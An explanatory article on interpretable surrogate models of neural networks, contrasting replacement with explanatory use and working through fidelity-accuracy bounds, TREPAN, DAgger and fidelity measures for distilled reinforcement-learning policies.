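# Replacing a model or explaining it: why an interpretability project must fix its objective in advance

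## Two uses for a readable copy of an opaque model

A surrogate model is a simple, readable model fitted to the outputs of a complicated one, usually a neural network. A neural network computes its answers from thousands or billions of learned numbers, and nobody can tell by reading those numbers why a given input leads to a given output. Engineers call such a model a black box. A white box is a model whose decision rules a person can read and follow. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) lists decision trees, rules and linear models as the kinds that researchers generally accept as readable.

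People either run a surrogate in place of the black box, or keep the black box in service and study the surrogate to learn how the black box behaves.

Suppose a hospital's emergency department uses a neural network to assign each arriving patient an urgency level from 1 to 5, based on age, pulse, blood pressure, temperature and main complaint. An analyst runs the network on last year's records and fits a list of if-then rules to the levels it gave. The hospital could then switch off the network and have nurses use the list instead, which is called replacement use. For this purpose, the rules only have to be short enough to follow and put the right patients first. If the network underrates elderly patients who have a serious infection but no fever, and the rules happen to rank those patients correctly, the hospital is better off with the rules.

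The hospital could instead keep the network running and give the rules to a safety officer, who reads them to find out how the network treats patients. This is explanatory use, and the same rules are now a bad result because they do not show the network's error. The officer finds nothing wrong with how the rules rank elderly patients and approves the network, which goes on underrating them.

The survey by Guidotti and colleagues makes a related distinction between methods that explain a black box, which take the black box and some data and return a readable mimic, and methods that design a transparent model, which take the data alone. Replacement use doesn't fit neatly into either category, since it starts from a black box and ends with a transparent model in service. That is probably one reason people confuse the two uses.

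### Rule extraction and TREPAN

The practice goes back to 1990s research on rule extraction, when neural networks were small by present standards but already too complicated to read. Many early methods worked only on networks with a particular architecture or training procedure. In the mid-1990s, Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* presented TREPAN, an algorithm that avoids this restriction because it needs only the network's answers to queries.

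TREPAN first replaces the true labels of the training examples with the network's own classifications. It then grows a decision tree, always expanding the node where doing so could most increase the tree's agreement with the network. It scores each node n as reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n)), where reach(n) is the estimated share of cases that arrive at the node and fidelity(n) is the share of those on which the tree and network agree. Ordinary tree algorithms run short of data near the bottom of a tree because every split divides the examples again. TREPAN avoids this by generating new cases that pass all the tests leading to the node and having the network classify them. In the experiments, each split was based on at least 1,000 cases. A split can be a single test or a test of the form "at least m of these n conditions hold". Growth stops at a node once nearly all its cases belong to one class,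 and Craven and Shavlik also capped the tree at 15 internal nodes.

On a set of 303 heart-disease records, the network classified 84.5% of test cases correctly and the TREPAN tree 81.8%. A tree that the standard algorithm C4.5 built directly from the data was correct on 71.0%. The TREPAN tree gave the same answer as the network on 94.1% of test cases. Craven and Shavlik reported both accuracy (how often the outputs are correct) and fidelity (how often they agree with the black box over a stated set of inputs). Their stated task was to describe the network, but they also stressed the advantage over C4.5, which matters mostly to someone who wants to classify patients with the tree. Rule extraction in the 1990s already included both uses, but nobody had distinguished them.

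### A tree with three leaves

TREPAN's trees classify each case independently. A tree can also control a system, in which case each decision affects the inputs that follow.

A standard practice problem, mountain car, puts a car in a valley with an engine too weak to drive straight up the right-hand hill. The controller receives two numbers. In the version that *Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes, position runs from −1.2 to 0.6 and velocity from −0.07 to 0.07, where a negative velocity means that the car is rolling left. At each step the controller can push left, push right or do nothing. The car starts at rest near the bottom and has to reach position 0.5. Here is a small tree, made up for illustration, that does the job:

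- Is the velocity below 0?
  - No: push right.
  - Yes: is the position below −1.0?
    - Yes: push right.
    - No: push left.

The tree is read from the top, one question at a time. A car at position −0.7 with velocity −0.02 gets a "yes" and then a "no", so the action is a push to the left. The car gains height from pushes in the direction it is already moving, as a playground swing does. *Interpretable Policies for Reinforcement Learning by Genetic Programming* (2017) showed experimentally that this rule alone gets the car to the top. The extra leaf only stops the car from pushing further left when it is already high enough to roll down and over.

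Whether a tree counts as a white box depends on its size. The user study in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (2017) offers a good practical test. It gave people a tree for cart-pole, a task in which a cart moves left and right to keep a pole upright, and asked which way the tree would push the cart at a pole velocity of 0.1, a pole angle of −0.2 and a cart position of 0.3. A person can work this out for a small tree. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) reports a perfect score on a version of cart-pole for a tree with one question and two leaves. The paper's tree for half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, had 9,757 nodes. A computer can still list the questions behind any one action of a tree that large, but a person cannot work through them unaided, as *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for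 Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues about deep trees.

### What an agent is

A controller of this kind is an agent, and its situation is usually modeled as a Markov decision process. At each step the environment is in some state s, which for mountain car is the car's position and velocity. The agent picks an action a according to its policy π, the rule that gives an action (or a probability for each action) in each state. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward. The process is called "Markov" because the probabilities of the new state and the reward depend only on the current state and action.

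A run from start to finish is an episode, and the return is the total reward collected over it:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and values below 1 make later rewards count for less. Reinforcement learning searches for a policy with a high expected return. In mountain car, the reward is −1 per step until the car reaches the goal, so an undiscounted return of −101 means the car took 101 steps.

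One more definition does a lot of work later on. The state distribution of a policy is how often each state occurs when that policy is in control. Over episodes of T steps it is

d_π(s) = (1/T) Σₜ P(the state at step t is s, with π in control).

The distribution of states depends as much on the policy as on the environment. In mountain car, a policy that always pushes right never gets the car out of the valley, so the car rocks near the bottom for the whole episode. Under the three-leaf tree, the car climbs both slopes. An average over "the states of mountain car" therefore means little unless we specify which policy produced those states.

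### Fitting a tree to a network

Suppose a neural network already drives the car well, and somebody wants a tree that does what the network does. The basic recipe is short:

1. Run the network for many episodes and write down the states it meets.
2. Next to each state, write down the action the network picked.
3. Give the table to a tree-fitting algorithm, with the states as inputs and the actions as the labels to predict.

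The usual algorithm for the last step is CART (Classification and Regression Trees). It tries questions of the form "is this number below this threshold?", keeps the one that best separates the actions, and repeats the search within each resulting group. A common measure of separation is Gini impurity, 1 − Σ pₖ², where pₖ is the share of a node's rows that carry action k. A node with equal numbers of "left" and "right" has an impurity of 0.5. If a question about velocity splits it into two nodes that are each 90% one action, the impurity of each is 1 − (0.81 + 0.01) = 0.18.

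Training a tree on a table of the network's choices is imitation learning, with the network as the teacher. It does not use reward. CART favours trees that agree with the teacher on the rows in the table, wherever those rows came from.

### Why the tree drifts, and what DAgger does about it

The table's rows came from the network's episodes, which becomes a problem when the tree drives the car. Suppose the tree disagrees with the network in 1% of the states the network visits. Eventually it takes a wrong action, and the car ends up in a state the network would not have reached. The table has few or no rows for such states, so the tree's action there is close to a guess. A second mistake becomes more likely, and it takes the car even further from the network's states. The two policies drift into different states because their actions differ, which is called covariate shift.

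Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, show how bad this can get. Suppose the learner's error rate on the teacher's states is ε, and each step incurs a loss between 0 and 1. A first mistake can happen at any of T steps, with probability of about ε each time, and it can spoil up to T steps after it. The extra loss can therefore reach T²ε, rather than the Tε one might hope for. With 100 steps and an error rate of 1%, T²ε is 100, the maximum loss for the entire episode. This is a worst case, but Ross and colleagues cite problems in which it happens.

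They also saw the effect in practice, with simple linear models as learners. In the racing game Super Tux Kart, a human expert steered laps of a track that floats in space, and the learner copied the steering. More laps from the expert did not reduce the number of times the kart fell off. The laps were all much alike, and none showed how to recover from a mistake. In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before reaching an obstacle. The data therefore had no examples of getting unstuck, and Mario kept getting stuck against obstacles.

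Their remedy is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. It starts with the basic recipe, then puts the learner in control, collects the states the learner reaches, and queries the teacher for the action it would have taken in each one. The teacher doesn't have to be driving to supply these answers. The algorithm adds them to the table with the earlier rows, fits a new learner to the whole table, and repeats the cycle. At the end, the researcher keeps the learner that did best on validation. After 15 rounds of about one lap each, the kart no longer fell off the track.

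DAgger's guarantee has limits. Ross and colleagues show that the learner's performance falls short of the teacher's by at most roughly uTε, where ε is now the error rate on states that the learners reach, and u is the most that one wrong action can worsen performance if the teacher takes over straight afterwards. If the teacher can recover within a few steps, u is small, but if one slip ends the game, u can be as large as T and the bound is no better than before. The proof also requires a convex loss function, which decision trees lack, so for trees the method is a heuristic, as Bastani and colleagues acknowledge. Their variant, VIPER, gives more weight to states in which a wrong action would do more harm. On a version of Pong, it reached a perfect score with a 769-node tree, where plain DAgger needed 7,967 nodes.

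DAgger is clearly a sensible correction for a tree that will replace the network. It is less clearly right for a tree that people will only study, because the network keeps control and may rarely enter the states that the tree's mistakes lead to. If three of the tree's twelve leaves cover those states, only nine are left to describe what the network actually does.

### The question to ask first

The choice of training method therefore depends on what the tree is for. Bewley (2020) complains that researchers often leave this open, and wants them to ask themselves the question in the paper's title, *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box Agent?*, before they start. Building a white box agent is replacement use, in which the tree will act and the researcher may discard the network once the tree is built. Interpreting a black box agent is explanatory use, in which the network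 will act and the tree is a "scientific instrument" for examining it. Bewley compares a tree of this second kind to sports analytics software, which nobody would use as a player in a soccer match.

Recent work includes clear cases of both uses. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, turn trained networks into trees of up to 1,024 leaves and then prune them. Their main pruning method tests each cut by running the smaller tree in the task, and keeps the cut only if the reward holds up. On mountain car, the unpruned tree had an average return of −102, against the network's −101. On a lunar landing task, the tree averaged 233 and the network 149, which they suggest may be because the network had overfitted. That result is very useful to someone who wants a better lander, but a tree that lands well is almost no help in finding out why the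 network lands badly.

A readable model used as a replacement does not need a teacher. In *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, Vos and Verwer (2024) train trees directly on reward. In a small chase game, VIPER's teacher network failed to learn, scoring 0.19 on average. The tree that VIPER copied from it scored 0.27, while the tree trained on reward scored the full 1.00.

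In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) use decision trees to explain neural networks rather than replace them. They want safety guarantees for networks that coordinate teams of five to seven simulated drones, but checking the networks directly is intractable. So they fit trees to 100,000 recorded state-action pairs, translate the trees into the input language of a program that calculates the probability of events such as collisions, and apply the results to the networks. The trees matched the networks' actions in 97.9% of held-out cases. Each tree has about 1,800 internal nodes, so it is easier for the checking program to analyze than for a person to read. Farooq and Iqbal also simulated the original networks, and the safety figures came within 0.6 percentage points of those from the trees. They needed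 this comparison because the networks will control the drones, whereas a team that planned to deploy the trees could have skipped it.

Bewley took the argument from a 2004 critique by Zhou. Zhou made it for models that classify cases one by one, where a surrogate's fidelity and accuracy can conflict.

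## Fidelity and accuracy in prediction

*Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* (Andrews, Diederich and Tickle, 1995) sets out four criteria for judging rules extracted from a neural network: fidelity, accuracy, consistency and comprehensibility, known together as FACC. Rules are consistent if those extracted from separate training sessions classify test cases in the same way, and comprehensible if they are few and each has few conditions.

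FACC was still the prevailing standard when Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, argued that its first two criteria conflict. Let X be a set of test cases, h(x) the correct answer for case x, f_N(x) the network's answer and f_R(x) the answer that the extracted rules give. Zhou defines

fidelity = 1 − P(f_R(x) ≠ f_N(x))

accuracy = 1 − P(f_R(x) ≠ h(x))

where P is the share of cases in X. The only difference is what we compare the rules with: the network in the first line, the truth in the second. Bewley replaces the count of mismatches with a general loss function, so that the definitions also cover models that output numbers. For models that output probabilities, Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, measures disagreement by the average squared difference between the two probabilities. Burger adds that a surrogate may faithfully reproduce the errors of its target, so its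 accuracy needs a separate check.

### Copying an error or correcting it

Zhou encountered the problem in his own work on REFNE, a method that Zhou, Jiang and Chen (2003) had built for extracting rules from an ensemble, which is a group of neural networks that classify jointly. One configuration of REFNE produced rules with high fidelity and moderate accuracy, and another did the reverse. FACC requires both qualities, so it does not determine which configuration a user should prefer.

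The 2004 paper reduces the difficulty to one test case. Suppose the emergency department's network now sorts patients into two groups, "urgent" and "can wait", and it puts an elderly woman with a serious infection but no fever in the second group. We add her to the test set and can revise the extracted rules for her case. If the rules put her in "can wait", they match the network and their accuracy drops. If they put her in "urgent", they are right and their fidelity drops. With only two possible answers, the rules must do one or the other. With more than two, they could also give a third answer, which would lower both accuracy and fidelity.

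Zhou calls this the fidelity-accuracy dilemma. It arises only when the network is wrong, because when the network is right, the same answer satisfies both criteria. The size of the conflict must therefore depend on how often the network errs. In a footnote, Zhou guessed that the dilemma is related to the number of training examples and to the complexity of the task and the network. He left the matter for future work, but we can work out much of it by simple counting.

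### A thousand patients

Say the network is right about 900 of 1,000 patients. A surrogate can depart from it in two ways: by correcting some of its 100 errors, or by spoiling some of its 900 right answers. Here are five possible surrogates:

| Errors corrected | Right answers spoiled | Accuracy | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 100% | 90% |
| 50 | 50 | 90% | 90% |
| 0 | 100 | 80% | 90% |
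| 0 | 0 | 90% | 100% |
| 100 | 100 | 90% | 80% |

Three of these surrogates have a fidelity of 90%, and their accuracy runs from 80% to 100%. That range can't be wider, because a surrogate that disagrees with the network about 100 patients can be right about at most 100 more or 100 fewer patients than the network. Three have an accuracy of 90%, and their fidelity also runs from 80% to 100%. It can't go lower, because the surrogate and the network are each wrong about 100 patients and so can disagree about at most 200.

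The surrogate in the last row is as accurate as the network, but it makes 100 mistakes, none of which the network makes. A safety officer who used it to find out which patients the network fails would identify the wrong patients.

For the general case, write a_N for the network's accuracy, a_R for the accuracy of the rules and F for fidelity. Let c be the share of all cases in which the rules correct the network, and s the share in which they spoil a right answer. With two classes,

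a_R = a_N + c − s

F = 1 − c − s

Since c and s cannot be negative, the difference between them is never larger than their sum. It follows that

|a_R − a_N| ≤ 1 − F

A surrogate's accuracy differs from the black box's by at most 1 minus its fidelity. The bound also holds with more than two classes, because replacing one wrong answer with another lowers fidelity without changing accuracy. Rules with perfect fidelity therefore have exactly the network's accuracy, as *NN2Rules* (2022) reports for rule lists that reproduce a network completely.

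Going from accuracy to fidelity, the guarantee is weaker. Two models can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so

F ≥ a_R + a_N − 1

If two models both have accuracy a, the share of cases on which they agree must be at least 2a − 1. Two models that are each right 90% of the time must therefore agree on at least 80% of cases, but for two models at 70% the guaranteed agreement is only 40%. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019) examines classifiers that perform almost equally well on the same data but give conflicting predictions, and proves a bound on the number of conflicts.

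A program can match a network's accuracy and still give different answers on individual cases. Trieu and Son (2026), in *xDNN(ASP)*, extract logic programs from neural networks and judge fidelity by comparing the program's accuracy with the network's. They reason that if the rules closely mirror the network, the two accuracies should be close. This follows from the first bound above, but the converse does not hold. In their best result on a simple synthetic task, the network was right 96.3% of the time and the program 94%, which is compatible with any fidelity from 90.3% to 97.7%. On a harder task, the accuracies were 91.9% and 83.4%, so fidelity could be anywhere from 75.3% to 91.5%. Counting the test cases on which the program and network agree would measure fidelity directly.

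All of these bounds assume that fidelity and both accuracies are measured on the same cases. Burger shows how much the choice of cases can matter. In a synthetic experiment, he fitted simple surrogates around 50 points where a network was almost undecided between two classes. The average squared disagreement was 0.0536 over the whole neighborhood of a point but 0.1094 close to the point, the area the surrogate was meant to explain.

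### What the published figures reveal

For a task with two classes, we can work backwards. The two equations above give

c = (1 − F + a_R − a_N) / 2

so anyone who reports fidelity and both accuracies has also reported, without meaning to, how many of the network's errors the surrogate corrected.

Craven and Shavlik published all three figures for TREPAN, their tree-extraction algorithm. In one task, which uses the voting records of members of the US Congress, the network was right in 92.2% of cases and the tree in 90.8%, and they agreed in 95.9%. The formula gives c = 1.35%. Since the network erred in 7.8% of cases, the tree corrected about one error in six and copied the rest, which is respectable for a tree meant to describe the network.

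Another task was to recognize promoters, the stretches of DNA where the copying of a gene begins. The network's accuracy was 90.6% and the tree's was 87.6%, with an overall fidelity of 85.7%. The network was wrong in 9.4% of cases, and the tree corrected it in 5.65% (c), or about 60% of its errors. In nearly 9% of all cases, the tree was wrong where the network was right. The tree agreed with the network in only about 40% of the cases the network got wrong, so somebody reading the tree to find those errors would miss most of them.

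The promoter tree also illustrates a limit of Zhou's argument. Adding the equations for a_R and F gives

F + a_R = 1 + a_N − 2s

As long as s is above zero, the rules are wrong in some cases that the network gets right, and correcting those errors raises both fidelity and accuracy. Further gains in accuracy must reduce fidelity point for point only when no such cases remain. Most small surrogates probably still have many such cases, which may be one reason researchers could pursue both criteria for years without noticing a conflict. Zhou claims only that high fidelity and high accuracy may be incompatible "in certain situations".

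### When the network is nearly perfect

A case can count differently towards fidelity and accuracy only if the network's answer differs from the correct one. This gives a third bound:

|F − a_R| ≤ 1 − a_N

If a network is right 90% of the time, any surrogate's fidelity and accuracy are within 10 percentage points of each other. At 99.9% they are within 0.1 percentage points, and for a perfect network they are equal, so there is no need to choose between them. Bewley remarks that we might then have much less reason to explain the network.

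Bewley warns that a surrogate can do very well on fidelity and very badly on accuracy, or the reverse. The bound also implies that, if we measure both as shares of cases, this can happen only when the black box is often wrong.

As a network becomes more accurate, the conflict between fidelity and accuracy shrinks on average, but it still matters to a safety officer looking for the network's failures. Suppose a network is right about 99,900 of 100,000 patients. A surrogate that is right about all of them has a fidelity of 99.9%, yet it reproduces none of the network's 100 failures.

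### "Using" neural networks or "for" neural networks

Zhou traces the dilemma to a confusion about goals. He distinguishes rule extraction *using* neural networks, where the network is only a tool for obtaining a good readable model, from rule extraction *for* neural networks. The first corresponds to replacement use and the second to explanatory use.

Zhou proposes splitting FACC according to the purpose of the extraction. Someone who extracts rules using a network should judge them by accuracy, consistency and comprehensibility (ACC), while someone who extracts rules for a network should judge them by fidelity, consistency and comprehensibility (FCC). This settles the puzzle about REFNE, because a hospital that wants to run the rules should take the accurate configuration, and one that wants to study the ensemble should take the faithful one. Zhou rules out mixing the two objectives, and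 Bewley agrees.

According to Bewley, a network can help train a surrogate even when fidelity to the network doesn't matter. It can label additional examples and supply probabilities instead of bare answers. If the network gives one patient a 51% probability of being urgent and another 99%, a plain table of answers lists both as "urgent", but a surrogate trained on the probabilities can learn from the difference.

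Zhou calls the first goal "principal" and the second "secondary". He starts from the view of Andrews and colleagues, who saw rule extraction as a way to give neural networks some explanatory ability. He argues that this is worth doing only on problems where networks are more accurate than the alternatives, because otherwise one should use an alternative. He concludes that the main aim must be an accurate and comprehensible system.

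This is the least convincing step in the paper. If the network is more accurate than any readable model, that is a reason to keep using it and explain it, which is the goal he ranks second. The ranking makes more sense if the rules can retain most of the network's accuracy, as they often could with the small networks and datasets of the time. Bewley keeps the distinction between the two goals but treats both as coherent research directions, without ranking them.

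Some later work makes the choice explicitly. *Metafeatures-based Rule-Extraction for Classifiers on Behavioral and Textual Data* (2020) names both purposes, chooses to mimic the black box, and so reports mostly fidelity. *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (2024) cites Zhou for the same division. It observes that related methods for tree ensembles, which combine the outputs of many decision trees, aim to produce a readable predictor and so should be judged mainly by accuracy on new data. Fidelity is still widely used. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists 34 references for comparing a surrogate's outputs with the black box's, beginning with Andrews and colleagues.

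### Rules that beat their network

The two goals come apart most visibly when the extracted rules are more accurate than the network they came from. Zhou cites six publications from 1993 to 2003 that observed this, including the REFNE paper. Another of the six is a workshop paper that Craven and Shavlik published in 1995. (In their better-known TREPAN paper, none of the four trees beat its network.)

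Such rules clearly succeed as replacements for the network. Making them perfectly faithful to it would lower their accuracy to the network's level.

For explanatory use, Zhou calls the rules' higher accuracy "not desirable", because the rules no longer describe how the network works. Bewley calls it "an actively bad result", because it may hide the network's limitations. For example, if a network is right 90% of the time and the rules 94%, the rules must correct the network's errors in at least 4% of all cases. The network errs in 10% of cases, so at least two fifths of its errors do not appear in the rules.

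Lower accuracy does not make rules a better explanation of the network. Rules that are right only 86% of the time must be wrong in at least 4% of cases where the network is right. A perfect copy has exactly the network's accuracy, but a very poor copy can have the same accuracy too, as the last row of the table showed.

In *NeuroRule*, for example, Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen (2026) use an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly varies and recombines rule sets and keeps the better ones. They call the score that drives the search "accuracy", but it measures agreement with a neural network. They then test the finished rules against the true labels. In one set of experiments on breast cancer data, they trained the network on the middle 80% of the data, holding back the patients with extreme measurements. On new patients from the middle range, the network was right every time and the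 rules were right 94.7% of the time. Because the network made no errors there, the rules' fidelity must also be 94.7%.

On the patients with extreme measurements, the network's accuracy dropped to 75.9%, while the rules scored 90.9%. The rules therefore disagreed with the network about at least 15% of these patients, and were right about at least 62% of those the network misclassified. But when the network was trained on the middle 95% instead, it scored 98.7% on the remaining patients and the rules scored 93.3%.

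Kodavanti and colleagues present their method as a way to make black-box networks explainable, with clinical audits as a leading application. The rules predict correctly in most of the cases that the 80% network gets wrong, so they do not reproduce most of its errors. They therefore suit a clinic that wants a short rule set to replace the network, but an auditor who wants to know how the network treats unusual patients should be wary of them.

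Kodavanti and colleagues also evolved rules without any patient records, by generating random inputs within the range of each measurement and having the network classify them. The new rules were less accurate, at 92.7% on the middle range and 86.7% on the extremes. Their explanation is that the network is unreliable where it had little training data, and that the new rules matched it more closely in those regions. They describe the result as noise that distorts the logic of the rules, which is fair if the rules will be used to classify patients. But if their explanation is right, the "noise" is what the network does with unusual inputs, and an auditor would want to see it in the rules.

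## Measuring a copy of an agent that acts

Zhou's dilemma depends on every case having a correct answer. A patient either needed urgent care or didn't, and the hospital can usually find out afterwards. An agent's actions have no such labels. In mountain car, every step gets the same penalty whichever way the controller pushes, so the penalty can't be used to grade individual pushes. A car at rest at the bottom of the valley can get out by rocking left first or right first. Only the return measures success, and it depends on the whole sequence of actions.

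For most tasks nobody knows the best possible policy, so we can't judge an action by whether that policy would take it. Several actions may also be almost equally good, so two controllers can disagree at many steps and both do well. *Policy Distillation* (2015), an early study of copying one network's policy into another, cites such near-ties as a reason not to train the copy on the teacher's single best action.

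Bewley therefore replaces accuracy with expected return. Fidelity is also no longer a single quantity, because the score depends on which states we average over. He ends up with six candidate measures and expects there are more. Each is reasonable for some purpose, but they can rank the same surrogates in opposite orders.

### Fidelity over which states?

For policies that always take the same action in the same state, fidelity is

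F = Σₛ d(s) · [π_W(s) = π_B(s)]

where π_B is the black box's policy, π_W is the surrogate's (W for white box), and the bracket equals 1 if the two actions match and 0 if they don't. The weights d(s) add up to 1 and set how much each state counts. We can choose them freely, since a teacher can supply its action for any state, however that state came about, as *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out.

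The obvious choice is to measure agreement on the states the black box itself encounters. The resulting score, F_B, is the share of those states in which the surrogate would do what the network does. Bewley treats it as the default for explanatory use. Because F_B is an average, a disagreement that loses the game counts no more than a harmless one. Li, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion*, trained small trees to copy a teacher network in a version of Pong where scores run from −21 to 21. A tree that learned only from the teacher's own games was about as faithful as the trees they compared it with, but it scored −7.6 on average, compared with the teacher's 21.0. In a car-racing task with 12 possible actions, *Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports that surrogates matching the network on up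 to about 60% of held-out frames were still essentially unusable as drivers.

F_B also leaves out the states the network avoids. Czarnecki, Pascanu and colleagues (2019), in *Distilling Policy Distillation*, observe that a teacher with little randomness visits only a small part of the state space, although it may have learned in training how to handle much of the rest. A surrogate can therefore score 100% on F_B and still be wrong about how the network would recover if a shove put it in one of the states it normally avoids.

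If we average over the surrogate's states instead, we get F_W, the share of the surrogate's situations in which the network would have done the same. DAgger targets F_W when it queries the teacher about states the learner has reached. F_W is useful to someone who wants a tree to drive as the network would, but it scores every surrogate on a different set of states. Suppose one tree copies the network for 99 steps and then drives off the road, which ends the episode. Its F_W is at least 99%. Another tree that finishes the lap but takes a slightly different line through each bend might score 70%.

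Czarnecki and colleagues showed how much the choice of states affects the comparison. They built 1,000 random grid worlds and trained copies of a teacher on states from three sources: the teacher's episodes, the copy's own episodes, and the episodes of a controller that moves at random. They measured the mismatch between copy and teacher over each kind of state. Training on the teacher's episodes worked best only when they measured the mismatch over the teacher's states. Training on the copy's episodes worked better over the copy's states and recovered the teacher's full return in about a third of the steps. Training on the random controller's episodes matched the teacher best across the whole grid, but it was very slow.

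They dismiss the comparison over the teacher's states as "an artificial scenario, which is rarely encountered in practice". That is fair if the copy will act, but this comparison is the normal one when the copy is used to explain the teacher.

Bewley's remaining version, F_interesting, averages only over states that someone has picked, perhaps because a mistake there would be serious or because they matter to a particular question. An analyst who wants to know what the network does when the car is high on the left-hand slope should measure agreement there and can ignore the rest of the valley.

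The usefulness of an agreement score depends on which states are selected for the comparison. *Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning* measures agreement over an even grid, which for mountain car has 100 positions and 100 velocities. An even grid gives a state that almost never occurs the same weight as one that occurs in every episode. In cart-pole, each episode starts with the cart near the center and the pole nearly upright, and a good controller keeps them that way, but the grid covers the full width of the track. The cart-pole grid also stops at velocities of ±0.05, although the task sets no limit on velocity. For one family of trees, agreement on this grid had no obvious relation to reward. The paper suggests that the rarely visited states may be the cause.

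### Two measures based on return

The expected return of the surrogate, with the surrogate in control, measures how well it does the task. Bewley writes it as

V̄_W = Σₛ d_W(s) · V_W(s)

where d_W is the surrogate's state distribution and V_W(s) is the return it can expect from state s onwards. This averages over every state on the way, so a mountain-car run of 101 steps comes out at −51. Published studies more often report the return from the start, which for the same run is −101. The two figures are not interchangeable.

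When the surrogate will replace the network, some form of expected return is clearly the right measure. But return is almost no evidence of whether the surrogate resembles the network. The lunar-landing tree, for example, outscored its own teacher. Even for replacement, return measures only what the reward covers. On cart-pole, where the reward required only that the pole stay above a certain height, Bastani and colleagues trained a network and a tree that both got a perfect 200. Neither was stable in the engineer's sense of settling at the upright position.

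A return also means little without a baseline. In *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, Keshari (2026) trained networks on eight video games from ProcGen, a benchmark that generates new levels automatically, and scored random play on the same levels. In the game heist, the trained networks averaged 2.88 on unseen levels, while random play averaged 3.15.

Bewley's other measure based on return is the difference |V̄_W − V̄_B|, which shows whether replacing the network with the surrogate would change the overall score. A tree that scores 50 points above the network gets the same value as one that scores 50 below, so the measure is a poor guide for choosing the better performer. It is also an unreliable guide to behavior, because there are many ways to get the same score. In the Pong experiments, trees grown with Li and colleagues' method performed about as well as those from VIPER.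 But on a standard measure of the distance between two distributions, the distribution of states for their trees was 0.0871 from the teacher's, while the distribution for VIPER's trees was 0.3445 away, about four times as far.

Comparing average returns can hide differences between the network and the tree, because differences from separate starting states can cancel. Suppose the network needs 80 steps from a start on the left and 120 from a start on the right, and the tree needs 120 and 80. Both average 100 steps, so the difference in average return is zero, although they differ by 40 steps from either start. *Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning* avoids this by taking the root mean square of the differences in return from each of 400 starting states in mountain car. As ordinary decision trees grew from depth 2 to depth 9, this error rose slightly while agreement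 with the network on the grid of states rose steadily, so the two measures would lead to opposite choices of depth.

### Occupancy

The last of Bewley's measures compares what the two agents do and where they do it at the same time. A policy's occupancy measure gives the frequency of each state-action pair when the policy is in control. For episodes of T steps, it is

ρ_π(s, a) = d_π(s) · π(a|s)

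where π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, use a version that discounts later steps. In either form, the expected return depends on the policy only through its occupancy. If the reward for taking action a in state s is r(s, a), the undiscounted return is T · Σ ρ_π(s, a) r(s, a), so two policies with the same occupancy must earn the same.

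To compare two occupancies we need a distance between distributions. Ho and Ermon use the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two, m = (ρ_W + ρ_B)/2:

D = ½ Σ ρ_W log₂(ρ_W/m) + ½ Σ ρ_B log₂(ρ_B/m)

With this scaling, D is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no pair in common. Ho and Ermon leave out the halves, which only changes the scale. Calculating D directly is rarely practical because recorded episodes contain only a tiny fraction of the possible pairs in a large environment, and where positions are continuous, two cars a millimeter apart have no pair in common. Ho and Ermon instead train a classifier to tell the learner's pairs from the expert's, and adjust the learner until the classifier can't. The loss of the best possible classifier is, up to a constant, the Jensen-Shannon divergence.

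Bewley argues that a perfect match on occupancy would settle everything. He relies on a result that Ho and Ermon quote, by which each occupancy measure belongs to exactly one policy. A surrogate with the network's occupancy would then be the same policy and would score perfectly on every kind of fidelity. The result comes from a formula that recovers the policy from its occupancy:

π(a|s) = ρ(s, a) / Σ ρ(s, a′)

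where the sum runs over all actions a′. In a state that the policy never visits, this is zero divided by zero. Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems*, who work with long-run averages, accordingly write that the policy is "arbitrary" in such states. *Provably Efficient Off-Policy Adversarial Imitation Learning with Convergence Guarantees* (2024) proves the one-to-one relation by first dropping every unvisited state. A proof in *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) even makes use of the gap, by altering a policy only in unvisited states and noting that its occupancy stays the same.

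So Bewley's claim needs a qualification. Equal occupancy guarantees equal returns and perfect scores on F_B and F_W, which then average over the same states. It guarantees nothing about F_interesting if the network doesn't normally reach the interesting states, which may be the ones a safety officer asks about.

In practice, a small tree won't match the network's occupancy exactly. Bewley notes that the search then ends at an imperfect compromise, and that reducing the divergence along the way may not raise fidelity or return.

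### The network's random policy or its most probable action

All of this assumes that we know the black box's policy. Many networks output a probability for each action, and the agent commonly either draws an action at random with those probabilities or always takes the most probable one. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a common setting in which the model is trained with random draws but takes the most probable action when deployed. The two methods give different policies, and a surrogate can be faithful to one but not the other.

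Keshari tested the same trained networks with both policies. In the game miner, random play scored 1.17 on new levels. The networks scored 5.93 when they sampled actions from their predicted probabilities and 0.60, worse than random play, when they took the most probable action. This happened in all six training runs. In fruitbot, taking the most probable action scored higher, with 25.79 against 22.89, so neither policy is always stronger. Keshari did not isolate the cause of the failure in miner, but one plausible reason is that an agent without randomness can repeat the same useless sequence forever, whereas random play eventually breaks out of it.

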